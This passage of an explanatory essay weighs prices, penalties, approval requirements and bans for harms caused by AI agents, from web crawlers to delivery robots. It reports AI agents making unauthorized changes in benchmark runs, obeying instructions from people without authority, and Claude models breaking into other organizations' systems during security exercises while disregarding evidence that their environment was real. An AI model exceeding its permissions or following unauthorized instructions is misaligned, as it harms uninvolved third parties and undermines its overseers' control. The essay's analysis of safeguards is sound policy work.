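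Cloudflare is also experimenting with payment for use instead of payment for crawling. Its *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it thousands of times, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Payment for use is worse at covering side effects, because a crawler that fetched a page a thousand times and never used it would owe nothing for the load on the server. It rewards writers, but a site would still need a rate limit or a separate charge to protect its server.

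The best arrangement for this case is for the website to post a price, with a modest default speed limit for visits too small to justify a deal. Evidence shows that an agent can pay such a price. The claim that the result would be better overall is an inference from the example, because no published data compare crawlers' gains with websites' losses.

### A delivery robot on a crowded pavement

A robot that hurries along a busy pavement delays people, makes them step aside and occasionally endangers them. It affects many people, and different ones every few seconds. The closest case in the sources is Seb Krier's example of a delivery truck whose agent pays to enter a street. Krier also suggests that taxis could pay a fee to cut through streets closed to traffic. But a household has a fixed address and can set its price in advance, while a pedestrian may meet the robot only once.

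Suppose that slowing down on one block costs the robot's operator 2 and is worth 0.10 to each of the 50 people there. Slowing down is then worth 5 to them in total, for a joint gain of 3. If each deal costs 0.08 in attention and payment, 50 deals cost 4, which is more than the joint gain. Some pedestrians would also let others pay.

A penalty of 0.10 for each person nearby gives the right result without any deals. Slowing down costs the operator 2. With 50 people nearby, the penalty for hurrying is 5, so the robot slows down. With five people, the penalty is 0.50, so the robot keeps its speed. A city could instead charge operators by the hour for using busy streets. This would encourage them to avoid those streets but would do less to slow a robot already there.

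However, counting people treats them all alike. Stepping off the kerb is a small nuisance to most pedestrians but may be impossible for someone in a wheelchair. A fixed duty for the robot to give way would protect that person better than a higher average penalty, and compulsory insurance could pay for injuries. Priority on a pavement is also a political choice. Krier would decide some community questions by equal vote instead of willingness to pay, and pavements seem a good candidate. All of these recommendations for the robot are theoretical.

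### An agent that edits shared company records

Inside a company, the people who depend on a record are usually few and easy to find, but their losses are hard to price. A wrong entry in a customer's file may do no harm for months and then drive the customer away. Payments between colleagues would make little sense when they all work for the same company, which can decide who may change what. Having the agent ask the person responsible for a record before changing it therefore suits this case better than bargaining over money.

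Direct evidence comes from 115 SABench tasks in which researchers told three models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or changing anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes | With instruction to ask | Goal met | With instruction to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

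For GPT-5.4, asking prevented about 13 unauthorized runs in every 100 and left about 17 more tasks unfinished. Asking was therefore worthwhile if the average unauthorized run did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an unfinished task. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the threshold was about 0.75 times. Asking may leave fewer tasks unfinished in practice, because the benchmark ended the run when the agent asked a question. In an office, a colleague could answer and the agent could carry on, although the colleague's time would also count against asking.

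Telling agents to ask first also left unauthorized changes in 5% to 12% of runs, because nothing enforced the instruction. In ClashBench, a similar reminder to leave existing work alone reduced the share of runs in which agents displaced another task, but only to 38.2%. A company should therefore make its software block changes to protected records until the right person approves them. For routine edits, keeping a version history takes less work than asking every time. It can restore an overwritten field but, as Shi and DiFranzo point out for software repositories, it can't recall a message that has already gone out, so messages need approval before the agent sends them.

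### Security tests that reached strangers' systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found them reckless, meaning willing to do harm in order to complete the exercise.

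Nobody had asked the affected organizations for consent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the first three incidents, reports that the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. One model also harmed a company without any information that the company existed, so it could not have asked for permission.

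A price would have been the wrong remedy because, like a price on theft, it would let anyone willing to pay override the owner's right to refuse. A payment also can't make exposed information secret again. And an agent that has persuaded itself that its surroundings are simulated may treat the price as simulated too.

A ban therefore fits this case, with compensation for any damage that still occurs. The ban also needs physical or technical barriers, because the models' own restraint wasn't reliable. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the real incidents. It has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. The argument for isolation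 rests on an account of actual events, while the argument against a price is a legal and economic inference.

### Combining the arrangements

One useful combination is a default penalty that an affected party can waive in return for payment. Suppose the crawler's penalty weight is high enough to keep it away from every website. A site that loses nothing from a visit can offer to lift the penalty for its own pages and charge for access. A fragile site doesn't have to do anything, whereas under a low default weight it would have to discover the crawler and pay it to stay away.

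If each deal costs 15, the high default with waivers gives a total of 130 for one site of each kind, compared with 110 for the best fixed weight. The advantage disappears once a deal costs 25. A high default therefore makes sense where agents can find the affected parties and negotiate cheaply, and a moderate one where they can't.

The agent also has to know who is entitled to lift the penalty. In Lia and Dipta's tests with all four complications, agents followed instructions from someone with no authority over the task in 46.2% of the runs where the message reached them. Such an agent might accept a false waiver from a stranger. Ordinary software should check a signed waiver before changing the penalty's weight, so that the decision doesn't depend on how convincing a message sounds. A waiver should also cover only the signer's own losses, so that if two websites share a server, neither can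 waive the other's protection.

Another combination gives the victim a right to damages but lets the two sides agree on something better. For example, the website could spend 15 on the cache that removes its loss and give up its claim in return for a payment. The agent would then earn 100 from full-speed crawling before the payment, compared with the 60 it keeps under damages alone, so any payment between 15 and 40 would leave both sides better off. The joint total would rise from 60 to 85, so the deal would be worthwhile if it cost less than 25 to arrange.

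Damages are also a good fallback when negotiations fail, if the principal can pay. But an agreement doesn't settle claims by people who never signed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, unless a contract provides for harm to them, any remedy comes from the common law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how such contracts would interact with negligence and an employer's or principal's liability when several agents are involved.

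Bans should apply to fewer cases than either of these combinations. Sending an email is irreversible, so a ban on every irreversible act would stop an office agent from doing much of its job. For a small irreversible act, the agent only needs to ask first. A ban is appropriate when the harm would be both permanent and severe, or when the people at risk can't give meaningful consent.

### Harm that no price can cover

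Pricing works worst for catastrophes. Suppose an action would earn a company $1 million but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the company shouldn't go ahead. But if it has only $1 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is $1,000, which will hardly affect its decision.

An authority could instead charge the company $10 million before it acts, which would stop it if the authority estimated the risk correctly. If the authority underestimated the risk by more than a factor of ten, the charge would fall below $1 million and the company would proceed. Such errors are likely for disasters that have never happened. A charge also leaves the choice to whoever expects to gain the most. If 99 companies decline to pay, the hundredth can still cause the catastrophe, and it may have gone ahead only because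 it overestimated its own gain.

Krier, the strongest advocate of bargaining among the writers discussed here, also excludes catastrophic risks from it. His system would price noise, diesel fumes and blocked views, but not a discovery that would let one person threaten civilization. Someone who intends to release a pathogen, he writes, "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He would have the state prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks, and adds that the same agent technology could help the state enforce its rules.

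A ban still requires a judgement about risk. In the example, a mistaken ban would cost $1 million in lost earnings, while a mistaken permission would cost $9 million on average, so the ban is the better choice if the authority thinks the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. The ban must also stop the act before it happens, since a penalty afterwards would come too late. The software that blocked crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town gives this approach some experimental support.
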